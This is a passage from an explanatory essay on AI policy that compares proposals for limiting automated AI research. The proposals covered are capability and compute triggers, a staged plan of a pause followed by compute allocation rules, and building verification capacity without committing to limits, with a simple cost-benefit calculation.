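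Triggers make agreement easier among people who disagree about the future. Someone who thinks automated AI research will never become dangerous can accept a rule that takes effect only if it does, because they expect it never to apply. But someone has to decide whether the triggering event has occurred. A cryptography trigger would have turned the US government's assessment of AI companies' recent discoveries into a decision with large commercial consequences, and the affected companies should not make that decision.

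A trigger can also come too late. Belfield notes that people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, or even released. He therefore prefers thresholds based on compute. But someone would have to lower them often, because training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year, according to Fist and colleagues.

The time it takes to activate the body counts towards the detection delay. If the staff need three months to assemble and another three to find a breach, the six-month total is just short enough in the earlier example at δ = 0.9, but twice as long as it can be at δ = 0.8. Regular drills would reduce the activation time, but running them frequently requires permanent staff.

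Lifland and colleagues would start sooner and proceed in stages. Their tentative proposal for the United States begins with a temporary pause in improving frontier models, which they say the government could order today with very little preparation. One option for the next stage would require companies to spend perhaps 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research. It would also require them to publish the code and results of that research, so auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety. Another option would bar companies from using any model in AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended.

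The final stage would be a limit on total risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system if officials run it well, but the easiest for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse, because estimates of risk are subjective. They put the bluntest rule first, when there is least time to prepare, and leave the rule that depends most on judgement until skilled assessors exist. The danger is that once the pause has made people less alarmed, nobody will build the later stages.

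### Building capacity without committing to limits

Fist and colleagues want the means of verifying a limit on AI research to exist in case a limit becomes necessary. They do not think the case for slowing research has been made, and they do not ask companies or governments to commit to a limit. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of their report, they write that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation now. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue more broadly for maximising a government's options before AI transforms society. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, writes that the IFP recommendations would give countries more options. He is not a neutral judge, because he co-founded Anthropic, which endorsed the July letter asking for such tools.

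Capacity that nobody uses is still worth paying for if the need is likely enough. Suppose it costs $100 million a year and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that governments will need it. It pays for itself if having it ready would then save more than

$100 million ÷ 0.05 = $2 billion.

The botnet Amodei fears would cost hundreds of billions, so even a small reduction in that damage would be enough. But the 5 per cent is a guess, and the calculation assumes that governments would use the capacity well.

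Critics on both sides doubt that assumption. People who want a slowdown now may see years of prototypes and prizes as an excuse for delay, and AI Frontiers has argued that inspectors could start work without either. People who fear regulation may expect officials to find a use for any monitoring system they have. Fist and colleagues try to address the second worry by favouring measures that would be useful even without an agreement to slow down. For example, verification tools could let companies prove to one another that they had left dangerous virology data out of a model's training.
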